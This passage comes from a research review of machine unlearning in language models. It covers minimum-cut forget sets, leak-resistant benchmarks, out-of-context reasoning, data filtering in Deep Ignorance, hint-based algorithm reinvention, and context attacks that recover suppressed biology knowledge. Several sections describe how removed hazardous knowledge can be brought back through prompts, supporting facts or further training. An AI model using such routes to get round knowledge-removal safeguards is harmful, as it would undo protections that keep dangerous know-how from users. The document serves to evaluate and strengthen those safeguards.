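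$$u(e) \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{t \in P} u(t) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every path } P \in \mathcal{Q}$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ is empty, only the first condition remains, and the definition reduces to superficial unlearning.

The method searches for paths by prompting the untreated model for related facts and decoding more names from its activations. A second model discards any path whose facts don't support the target. The method then weights each fact by the untreated model's confidence in it, finds the cut with the lowest total weight, and adds the facts in that cut to the forget set.

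Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using the 100 Harry Potter relationships with the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus the cut, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found. The table gives their results for negative preference optimization with a retain set. The path score is 1 when every supporting path has a fact the model now gets wrong, and 0 when the paths are on average as strong as before. "Neighbors" is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

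| Model and forget set | Facts to forget | Path score | Neighbors | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untreated | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Qwen, targets and cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, targets and all support | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Gemma, untreated | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
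| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Gemma, targets and cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |
| Gemma, targets and all support | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |

On Qwen, the cut gave most of the benefit of removing every supporting fact while preserving far more of the neighboring knowledge. On Gemma, the tradeoff was less favorable. With each of five unlearning methods, adding the cut gave a higher path score than removing the targets alone.

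In a larger run over 200 targets, the search found about 20 supporting paths per target on Qwen, but cutting the paths for 100 targets required forgetting only 136 additional facts, or 1.4 per target. The paths must overlap heavily, so the redundancy was much lower than the number of paths suggests. The average understates how many additional facts must be forgotten to cut off a single target, since one removed fact can break paths for several targets, and some targets may lie on one another's paths.

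About half of the improvement came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the path score in the table's first comparison rose from 0.555 to 0.716. The rest of the rise, to 0.883, came from the choice of facts in the cut.

Removing only the targets can also weaken their supporting paths more than the word "superficial" implies. Plain gradient ascent on Qwen's 100 targets gave a path score of 0.799, so the forgetting had spread to many supporting facts. But when Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and takes less compute, three of the five methods gave negative scores, meaning the model had become more confident in the paths overall. Whether supporting facts survive therefore depends a lot on how the developer removes the targets.

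A model can get a perfect path score because it is broken. When Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Gemma's full set of supporting facts, the path score was 1.000, but the scores for neighboring facts and reasoning both fell to zero. MMLU fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, whereas the reasoning tasks required the model to write an answer. Much of the evidence that unlearning preserves general ability comes from MMLU, so this result is a good reason to add a second test that requires written answers.

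The method also works less well on larger forget sets. The average path score on Qwen fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. The search may have missed more paths for the additional targets. On Gemma, decoding names from activations raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376, so a developer who looked only at the model's written answers would have missed many. A field such as virology has far more than 200 facts, and nobody has a complete list of the paths between them.

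These scores measure whether the model retains the supporting facts, not whether it combines them. They also count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so a model that has merely learned to output "Unknown" would appear to have lost the facts. There is good evidence that retained facts often imply a removed one, but it is less clear how often a treated model would make the deduction.

### Six routes to one fact

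A more direct test is to ask questions whose answers depend on the removed fact. If unlearning has removed the fact that a man was a French citizen, the model should also have trouble naming the continent of his citizenship. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions and uses it to test six unlearning methods on three models.

The questions have six logical structures. Chained questions, like the one about the continent, need two facts in sequence. Negated-consequence questions contain a rule and the fact that its result doesn't hold, and the model must reason backward from them. The other four structures require the model to eliminate alternatives, recognize that two names refer to the same thing, apply a general rule to a case, or find a property that two things share. The main version has 500 questions of each type.

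They score forgetting relative to the accuracy before unlearning:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}\right)$$

The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. PALU makes the probabilities of the most likely next words more even at sensitive points, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

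| Question type | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | PALU | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chained | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 11.3 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Negated consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −43.9 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Same thing, two names | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
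| Rule and case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −26.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Shared property | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 87.9 | 72.5 |

Task vectors scored 63.5 on chained questions but 27.6 on questions about a negated consequence. A developer who tested only chained questions would have greatly overestimated the forgetting. With 500 questions of each type, a gap this large is very unlikely to be noise.

A negative score means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. Attention shifting scored −54.8, so accuracy rose by more than half. Removing facts shouldn't make a model better informed, so the improvement probably comes from a change in how it answers. The grading may contribute, because an AI judge marked a reply correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. A model that had started to write longer replies or list several possibilities could therefore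 have gained marks.

Guessing could produce gaps between question types even if the model had forgotten every fact equally. Suppose accuracy is 80% on two types before unlearning, and afterward the model can only guess. If guessing succeeds 10% of the time on the first type and 50% on the second, the model loses 87.5% of its original accuracy on the first and 37.5% on the second.

Some questions may not require the removed fact. In one of the published examples about a negated consequence, the model is told that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't, and it has to state what follows. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that the person isn't his student. If many of these questions are similar, the task-vector score of 27.6 reflects the model's ability to reason more than its memory of the removed fact.

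Damage to the model could also produce gaps. RMU lowered accuracy by only 22% on direct questions but by 81% on elimination questions. The model still knew most of the facts, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Qian and colleagues report that Llama kept 99.2% of its BIG-Bench Hard score after RMU, so any damage must have been specific to certain kinds of question. PALU halved that score, which makes its high forgetting scores hard to interpret.

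Which questions are hardest to suppress also depends on the method. Questions about a negated consequence were among the hardest to suppress with task vectors, but gradient ascent suppressed them more than any other type. The route from the question to the fact therefore can't fully explain the difficulty. Asking the same six kinds of question about facts that nobody tried to remove would show how much of each score comes from general damage to the model.

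These results are also difficult to treat as evidence of deduction because Llama could still recall many of the target facts after unlearning with task vectors. It answered 82.9% of direct questions correctly before unlearning, and a direct score of 59.0 means it still answered about 34% correctly afterwards. A correct answer to a chained question may simply mean that the method had not removed the fact.

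Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, provide some evidence that forgetting trained on one kind of question can carry over to another. They trained Llama-3-8B to forget facts using only direct questions, while preserving its answers about neighboring facts. On chained questions not used in training, their method scored a perfect 1.000 for forgetting, compared with 0.406 for negative preference optimization. The score for unrelated facts about the same subjects fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. Forgetting was less complete, at 0.725, on questions that reversed the relationship, such as asking which country has a given capital.

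The forgetting score depends on how few words of the right answer appear in the reply, so any wrong text counts as forgetting. A model that lacked the facts would still guess a few answers right. A perfect forgetting score on several hundred questions therefore suggests that the model had learned to give useless replies to this kind of prompt, rather than becoming like a model that never saw the facts.

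### Evidence scattered through training

Every fact in a supporting path is necessary, so removing one breaks the path. Training data can also contain evidence that accumulates over thousands of statements, and removing a few of those makes almost no difference. Researchers call a model's use of such evidence out-of-context reasoning, because the information comes from training and not from the prompt. The main early demonstration is the unnamed-city experiment in *Connecting the Dots*. After training only on distances and directions, GPT-3.5 correctly named the cities behind labels such as "City 50337" 56% of the time.

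Another task in the same work shows how little each statement needs to contribute. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The trained versions of GPT-3.5 were inaccurate when asked for the probability of heads, but the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers identified the right coin in 22 of 24 cases.

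The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 learned to state simple arithmetic functions from input-output examples, but it struggled with more complicated ones. It also did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better on every task that both models attempted. The researchers still thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

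Later experiments also had mixed results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studied abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put such replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

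GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin more often after seeing replies in German. It had no similar success with the other two names, and became less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably infer any of the names. Replying in German is a much more obvious clue than a preference for vowels, which may explain the difference.

Some inferences from training are much broader. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in general as if it were living in that century, though none of the training examples included that instruction. The model had apparently inferred a common explanation for the examples, which is the same kind of inference as identifying Paris from a set of distances.

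A model can also draw false connections. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and argue that the same mechanism produces both valid inferences and errors. The models learn to associate ideas that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A model that appears to have recovered a removed fact may therefore have produced a plausible falsehood, so a test of recovery needs to include cases where the obvious inference is wrong.

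Scattered evidence is mainly a problem for filtering training data, and may be less of a problem for removing knowledge after training. GPT-3.5 failed to identify the city when the distances were only in its prompt, so the researchers think it worked out the city during training, not when they asked the question. If so, the finished model stores the conclusion, and a developer could try to remove it. The thousands of statements behind the conclusion would matter again only if the model could still recall and combine them.

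### Whether deducible knowledge should count

One could object that the developer didn't ask the model to forget deducible facts. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) uses the classical standard, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains only the statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the retrained model would still be trained on the fact that Arthur is the father of both, and could deduce that they are siblings. An unlearned model that does the same has met the standard. A model that has also lost the facts about Arthur has forgotten too much.

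*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes information that appears literally in the training data from information that is latent in it, including simple deductions. Someone who asks a company to delete a document has a clear claim to have its literal contents removed, but it's much less clear that the request covers every conclusion a model could draw from other people's documents.

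The objection seems right for requests to delete particular data, but it is weak for hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants to keep a model from explaining how to do something dangerous needs to prevent the explanation whether the model memorized it or deduced it from harmless textbooks. But preventing the deduction means removing some of what the textbooks teach, and the minimum-cut results suggest that the loss can be large even for family relationships in a novel.

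The choice also affects what the reference model should not have been trained on. A model that was not trained on the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" can still learn that fact from distances. That model is the right comparison for a deletion request, but for hazardous knowledge the reference model should also have lacked enough evidence to infer the answer. This would mean leaving some harmless facts out of its training data as well.

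## Clues and facts supplied in the prompt

A developer who keeps supporting facts out of the training data can't stop a user from typing them into a prompt. In that case, premise 1 concerns what a model can infer from the user's cues, and premise 4 concerns whether a treated model can still use those cues. As before, a correct answer is evidence that the removal failed only if a model that never learned the fact would have failed on the same prompt.

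### The argument about ununlearning

Shumailov and colleagues use "ununlearning" to mean reintroducing, through the prompt, knowledge that a model has lost or never had. It depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or a definition from its prompt without changing its weights. Even perfect unlearning leaves simpler facts in place, and a user can describe the target using them, as in the tiger and zebra example. Shumailov and colleagues assume that in-context learning then lets the model reason from the description and behave as though it had learned the target.

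If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ a set of inputs about the removed material, ununlearning has succeeded when

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

Shumailov and colleagues concede that the filters they recommend are limited because a request's harm can depend on its context, and that a refusal can help a malicious user identify dangerous requests. They also exclude requests to delete private data, which seems right because someone who types private data into a prompt already has it.

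The assumption about in-context learning is the most doubtful part of the argument. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a description alone isn't enough for some tasks.

The formula also doesn't limit what the prompt can contain. If the prompt contained all the removed text, the formula would be trivially true, and the user would learn nothing. Suppose again that the Eiffel Tower could be in any of four cities, giving two bits of uncertainty. If the prompt rules out two of the cities and the model then always picks the right one, the prompt supplies one bit and the model supplies the other. If the prompt rules out three, the model supplies nothing. The risk therefore depends on how much the model adds to what the user already had.

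Ununlearning limits what removal can promise but doesn't show that any removal has failed, since the argument starts by assuming that the removal was perfect. *Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably adds little. I find this less convincing, because a person who finds a technical paper may still need help to understand it. A model that explains the paper or combines it with others could add a lot without having stored any of their contents.

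### Models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to testing a perfect removal because the training data for its filtered models contained little of the target material. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

To build the filter, they had another language model list key terms from the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared about half, so the filter removed only 4.96% there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

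The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. Measuring what the models had failed to learn was harder, because a model that knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest option, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers kept 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. They also rated each answer separately on 1,076 questions, so that a model couldn't compare the options. On this second test, the filtered models scored at about chance.

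The filtered models also held up well when trained further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers ran this training for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models whose safeguards were added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' hazard scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. This is what you would expect if the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover. The researchers caution that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

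In another experiment, the researchers added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false documents shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Biology text in a prompt might have the same effect, so a higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean a model has recovered knowledge.

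To test how well the models could use supplied information, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget set. For each abstract, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This result supports the assumption about in-context learning, but only for prompts that more or less state the answer. It provides little evidence for premise 1, because a model can find an answer in an abstract without inferring anything from separate cues. Performance on these questions also isn't evidence that the filter failed, since the researchers chose questions that any competent reader could easily answer.

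Models treated with circuit breaking, by contrast, resisted giving the right answer even when the prompt included the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining this method with filtering. However, no model withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers also see an advantage in a model that can use hazardous material without storing it. A company that controls access to its model could keep the material in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it.

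### Whether a model should use what it has forgotten

A model that can't use a passage in its prompt about a forgotten subject may be safer or merely damaged. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is damaged when the removed material is harmless but protected, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a user's own records. The developer may have to delete this material from the weights, but a user who pastes it into a prompt should still get a useful answer.

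One study tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned facts about invented authors. In one example, the prompt states that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and then asks where she grew up. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), a small Gemma model answered "Tokyo". After representation misdirection (RMU), it produced meaningless syllables.

Peng and colleagues propose adding a third term to the usual training objective:

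$$\mathcal{J} = -\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_c\, C$$

The new term, $C$, measures how much the treated model's predictions differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten passage. Keeping $C$ small trains the model to continue using the passage. An AI judge scored answers for correctness from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average scores. The UNDIAL method trains the model toward altered word probabilities on the forget set.

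| Model and method | No passage | Passage | No passage, new term | Passage, new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

RMU's results changed the most. With the new term, the model still failed almost every question without the passage but answered nearly all of them correctly with it, as a model never trained on these authors would. By the classical standard for unlearning, a score of 0.99 with the passage is therefore better than 0.00. The new term made NPO's unlearning slightly worse, raising its score without the passage by 0.06 on both models.

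A developer removing hazardous knowledge might still prefer the version that produces gibberish. But that version's failure to use the passage in the prompt isn't evidence that it has lost the stored fact, because the original RMU training could have made the model fail on anything that resembles the forget set, whether or not the fact is still in the weights.

The passages in these tests usually contained the answer in nearly the same words as the question. Peng and colleagues also tried longer, noisier passages and some with conflicting statements. Scores fell on these, but the new term still helped a lot.

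### Twenty algorithms and three levels of hint

In the most detailed experiment on partial information, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*) made three models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them programming problems that require the forgotten algorithm. Solutions had to be correct and fast enough, and the researchers checked accepted programs by hand.

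The researchers first trained each model to give replies such as "I don't know". They then rewarded replies that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. After this unlearning, an AI judge found, on average, no knowledge of the algorithm in 90% to 96% of the models' replies to test questions.

Each problem came with no hint, a high-level hint about the general approach, or a step-by-step description. The models made 128 attempts at each hint level, spread over eight versions of the problem. If a program failed, the treated model itself explained the failure and could try again, for up to 20 rounds. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts.

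| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

The hints made little difference to the original models but a large difference to the unlearned ones. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the gap between the original and unlearned versions was 50.6 points with no hint, 39.0 with a high-level hint and only 6.8 with a step-by-step hint. Without a hint, none of the three unlearned models ever solved the problems for nine of the 20 algorithms, but with step-by-step hints, at least one model solved them for every algorithm.

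The step-by-step hints may supply the algorithm itself. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two large matrices by splitting each into four blocks and using seven smaller multiplications instead of the obvious eight. Strassen's discovery was the seven products, and the step-by-step hint lists all of them, along with the formulas for combining them. The unlearned Gemma model always failed with no hint or a high-level hint, but succeeded 88.3% of the time with the step-by-step hint. This shows that it could turn a description into a program, which a model that had never encountered the algorithm might also do.

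Even the high-level hints vary in how much they reveal. The hint for Strassen's algorithm is only to divide the matrices into quadrants and use fewer than eight multiplications. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes through a network, and its hint gives the central idea of repeatedly picking the closest unvisited point and using it to update the distances to its neighbors. The averages in the table therefore combine results from hints that point toward an answer and hints that nearly state it.

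Some improvements can't come from recovered memories. When given step-by-step instructions for reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of rearranging text, unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded on 37.5% of attempts and the original model on 0.8%. The original model seems to have had almost no skill for the hint to restore, so the unlearned model may just have followed the instructions more closely. Zhao and colleagues think that detailed hints sometimes hurt the original models by drawing them away from a method they could recall.

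The successes without hints are more relevant to premise 1, but they have two possible explanations. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the consecutive run of numbers with the largest sum, takes only a few lines of code. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed no knowledge of it on any test question, yet it solved 96.1% of the problems. The model may have worked out the algorithm again, or it may have kept the ability to write the code and lost only the ability to talk about it, since the forget set contained questions about concepts and no programming problems.

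The majority-vote algorithm finds an item that makes up more than half of a list, using one pass and a single counter. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded on 96.1% of attempts without a hint, but the unlearned version failed every time, even with the high-level hint. Unlearning on a narrow set of questions about concepts had therefore also blocked a short, simple program, which is evidence for removal.

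A model can also fail after unlearning for reasons other than forgetting the targeted algorithm. Unlearning one algorithm sometimes damaged a model's other abilities. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking never managed Strassen's algorithm without the step-by-step hint, so the unlearned version's failures without that hint are not evidence of forgetting.

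Zhao and colleagues also showed that a model can easily fail to use knowledge it still has. They left the weights unchanged and blocked the tokens that the models used to begin the names of algorithms. Gemma-4-12B's average success rate fell from 80.3% to 48.9%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's from 80.7% to 57.9%. On Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors large numbers, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rate fell from 75.0% to zero. The models still had the knowledge, so the name must have served as a cue for retrieving it. Blocking common tokens also lowered scores on other reasoning tests, but only by a few points on average.

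A treated model that fails without a hint may still have the algorithm but have lost the usual way of accessing it. Only a comparison with a model that never learned the algorithm could show whether the treated model still has it.

Extra rounds of feedback did not replace hints. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking received explanations of its failed attempts, its average success rate without hints rose from 20.5% to 30.1%, or to 36.6% if a stronger model wrote the explanations. But it solved problems for only 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three conditions.

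The unlearned models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the best current models. Their failures to reinvent an algorithm are poor evidence about what a stronger model could reinvent. Zhao and colleagues also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so a surprising result for a single algorithm may not repeat.

### Questions and answers as context

The hints about algorithms described the missing knowledge directly. Text on a related subject might instead help a model retrieve something it still stores, which would be better evidence that the removal failed. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested this as part of WMDP++, an extension of the WMDP benchmark. They put solved questions in the prompt before each hazard-related biology question and varied the number and subject of the solved questions.

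The solved questions came from WMDP, from a new set of safe questions on neighboring topics, or from school and college biology exams. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that Zephyr-7B answered correctly. ELM trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting update so that it interferes less with retained knowledge.

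| Zephyr-7B | No context | WMDP questions | Neighboring topics | School and college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 28.8 |

The ELM model recovered most of its lost accuracy after reading ordinary biology questions. Those questions are unlikely to contain the answers to expert questions about pathogens, so the knowledge must have come mainly from the model's weights. The least relevant context helped the most. If the model had been inferring answers from the solved questions, more relevant ones would probably have helped more. It is more likely that the ordinary questions shifted the model out of the novice-like behavior that ELM had trained into it. Premise 4 holds for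 this model, but the effect was much weaker on Llama-3-8B, where ELM's score rose from 33.2% to at most 39.1%.

Context never raised accuracy on either model with the other four methods. Diamant and colleagues still conclude that their context tests help show that many methods only suppress knowledge, but the results support that conclusion only for ELM.

But the low scores aren't good evidence that the knowledge was removed either, because the context also stopped these models from answering safe questions. Zephyr-7B treated with SimNPO correctly answered 67% of the questions on neighboring topics with no context, but exactly 25% when solved questions came first. The untreated model scored 98% or more throughout. Across the four methods and two models, 14 of the 16 scores with context were exactly 25%.

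A model that guesses independently on 100 questions with four options has only about a 9% chance of getting exactly 25 right. The obvious explanation for these scores is that the models chose the same letter every time and each letter was correct for 25 questions. A model that never learned about pathogens wouldn't do this when it saw a few biology questions. The test therefore can't settle whether premise 4 is true for these four methods, because the answers of a model that ignores the questions don't show what it stores.

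The safe questions also revealed damage that the usual benchmarks had missed. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and about three points on school and college biology, but its score on the safe questions about neighboring topics fell from 98% to 47%. The size of this drop is somewhat uncertain because there were only 100 questions in each field, GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. Untreated Llama-3-8B also got a perfect score on supposedly PhD-level biology questions, which suggests that some of them were easy to guess from the options.

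### Concepts erased from image models

Text-to-image models face a similar problem, because a prompt can evoke an object or an artist without naming them. Developers often erase a concept by redirecting it to a substitute, called an anchor, so that a request for a dog might produce some other animal. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens possible anchors for how much they overlap with contexts associated with the erased concept. This precaution makes sense if associated words can partly bring the concept back.

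They also measured how widely each erasure was spread through the model. They copied one component at a time from the erased model into the original and recorded how much the concept weakened. If $p_u$ is the share of the total effect due to component $u$, and there are $n$ components, the spread is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\exp\Big(-\sum_u p_u \log p_u\Big)$$

With 16 components, an effect that comes entirely from one of them gives $D = 1/16$, while an effect shared equally by eight gives $D = 1/2$.

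Zhang and colleagues calculated this for 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 100 kinds of object. The effects for celebrities were concentrated in a few components, and erasure removed celebrities more completely. The effects for styles and objects were more spread out, and both were harder to erase. The same pattern appeared within each group. For example, the effects for "dog" were more spread out than those for "corgi", and erasing "dog" depended more on the choice of anchor. This fits the idea that distributed encoding makes removal harder, but it is only a correlation. "Dog" also covers many more appearances than "corgi", which could explain both the wider spread and the weaker erasure.

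### Hazard words that disrupt harmless answers

Unlearned language models can also fail on a harmless question because of certain terms elsewhere in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked several of these models which pigment makes plants green. A model treated with RMU correctly answered "chlorophyll". When the same question followed a preface about a safety review containing terms such as "biosecurity", the model produced a few words and then a run of repeated letters.

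The effect was large in broader tests. The RMU model scored 56.4% on MMLU when the questions stood alone, but 29.4% when a WMDP example came first. With a correction for blind guessing, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 42% to about 6%. A smaller intrusion, inserting hazard-related material into the question itself, lowered the score only to 51.5%.

This may happen because RMU trains a model to push activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. Words typical of the forget set could trigger the same push in a harmless prompt, and attention could then spread the disruption to later tokens. If so, RMU works partly by detecting hazardous vocabulary, and a low score on prompts full of it may reflect that detection more than what the model still stores.

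Ling and colleagues tried to reduce the disruption by moving activations on forget-set text toward those the model has on nearby harmless text, which later layers can still process. The resulting model scored 56.6% on MMLU alone and 43.0% after a WMDP example. That is much better than RMU, but one irrelevant example still lowered its score by more than 13 points.

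## Whether repetition in training makes a fact harder to remove

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested whether a fact learned in several wordings resists unlearning more than a fact learned in one, and found that, if anything, it resists less. A natural guess would be that it resists more. Well-known facts appear on the internet in thousands of wordings, and if a model stored a fact roughly once per wording, a developer who removed one copy would leave the others.

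### One wording or three

Their main dataset was an expanded set of invented families, with 862 facts about 100 people. They also used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models on the families and one on the authors. One version of each model was trained on every fact in a single wording, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". The other was trained on three wordings of each fact, including "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry".

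The researchers then tried to remove either 100 of the family facts or everything about two of the authors, using gradient ascent or task vectors. The unlearning text was the original training sentences, one new wording of each fact, or three new wordings of each.

Stronger unlearning removes more of the target but also more of everything else, so they ran each method at a range of strengths. At each strength they measured how probable the model found the right answers, using wordings that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Dividing by the values before unlearning gives the share of target knowledge and the share of other knowledge that remain. Their score is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first. It is 0.5 if both fall together, and 1 if all the target knowledge goes before anything else does. Suppose that 80% of the other knowledge remains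 when half the target knowledge has gone, and that the curve is straight on either side of that point. The area is then

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 + 0.8}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.8 + 0}{2} = 0.65$$

Wu and colleagues compared the two versions in 24 settings, using two measures in each, and reported that the paraphrased version did as well or better in 44 of the 48 comparisons. (The count is 43 using their published, rounded scores.) When they tested the models on the training sentences instead of new wordings, the count was 39 of 48.

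Half of these comparisons mean less than they seem to. The second measure skips the division by starting values, which favors a model that knew more to begin with. Paraphrases had raised Llama2-7B's average probability for the right answer on new wordings from 0.47 to 0.68. If target and other knowledge both start at $s$, and the normalized score is $N$, the second measure works out to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + s^2\left(N - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

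A higher $s$ gives a better result on the second measure even when forgetting is equally selective. In one setting, the versions with one wording and three wordings both had a normalized score of 0.62, but on the second measure they scored 0.53 and 0.57, respectively.

On the normalized score alone, the paraphrased version won or tied in 19 of 24 settings, and the average rose from 0.605 to 0.635. Some of that gain comes from the settings that reused the training sentences, where the paraphrased version also had three sentences per fact to unlearn from instead of one. In the other settings, the average rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. Contrary to the natural guess, paraphrasing clearly didn't make facts harder to remove, but these results are too weak to conclude that it makes them much easier to remove.

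### Facts woven into a passage

Real documents rarely give one fact per sentence. In another version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues taught the models a paragraph of biography about each person, again in three wordings. Each fact to be removed therefore shared a paragraph, and often a sentence, with facts to be kept. The table averages the normalized scores for the family facts over three models, two algorithms and the two kinds of new unlearning text.

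| How the models learned the facts | Facts to remove | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.63 |
| Three wordings per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 |
| Biographical paragraphs | 100 scattered facts | 0.50 |
| Biographical paragraphs | All 102 facts about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs made of separate sentences | 100 scattered facts | 0.61 |

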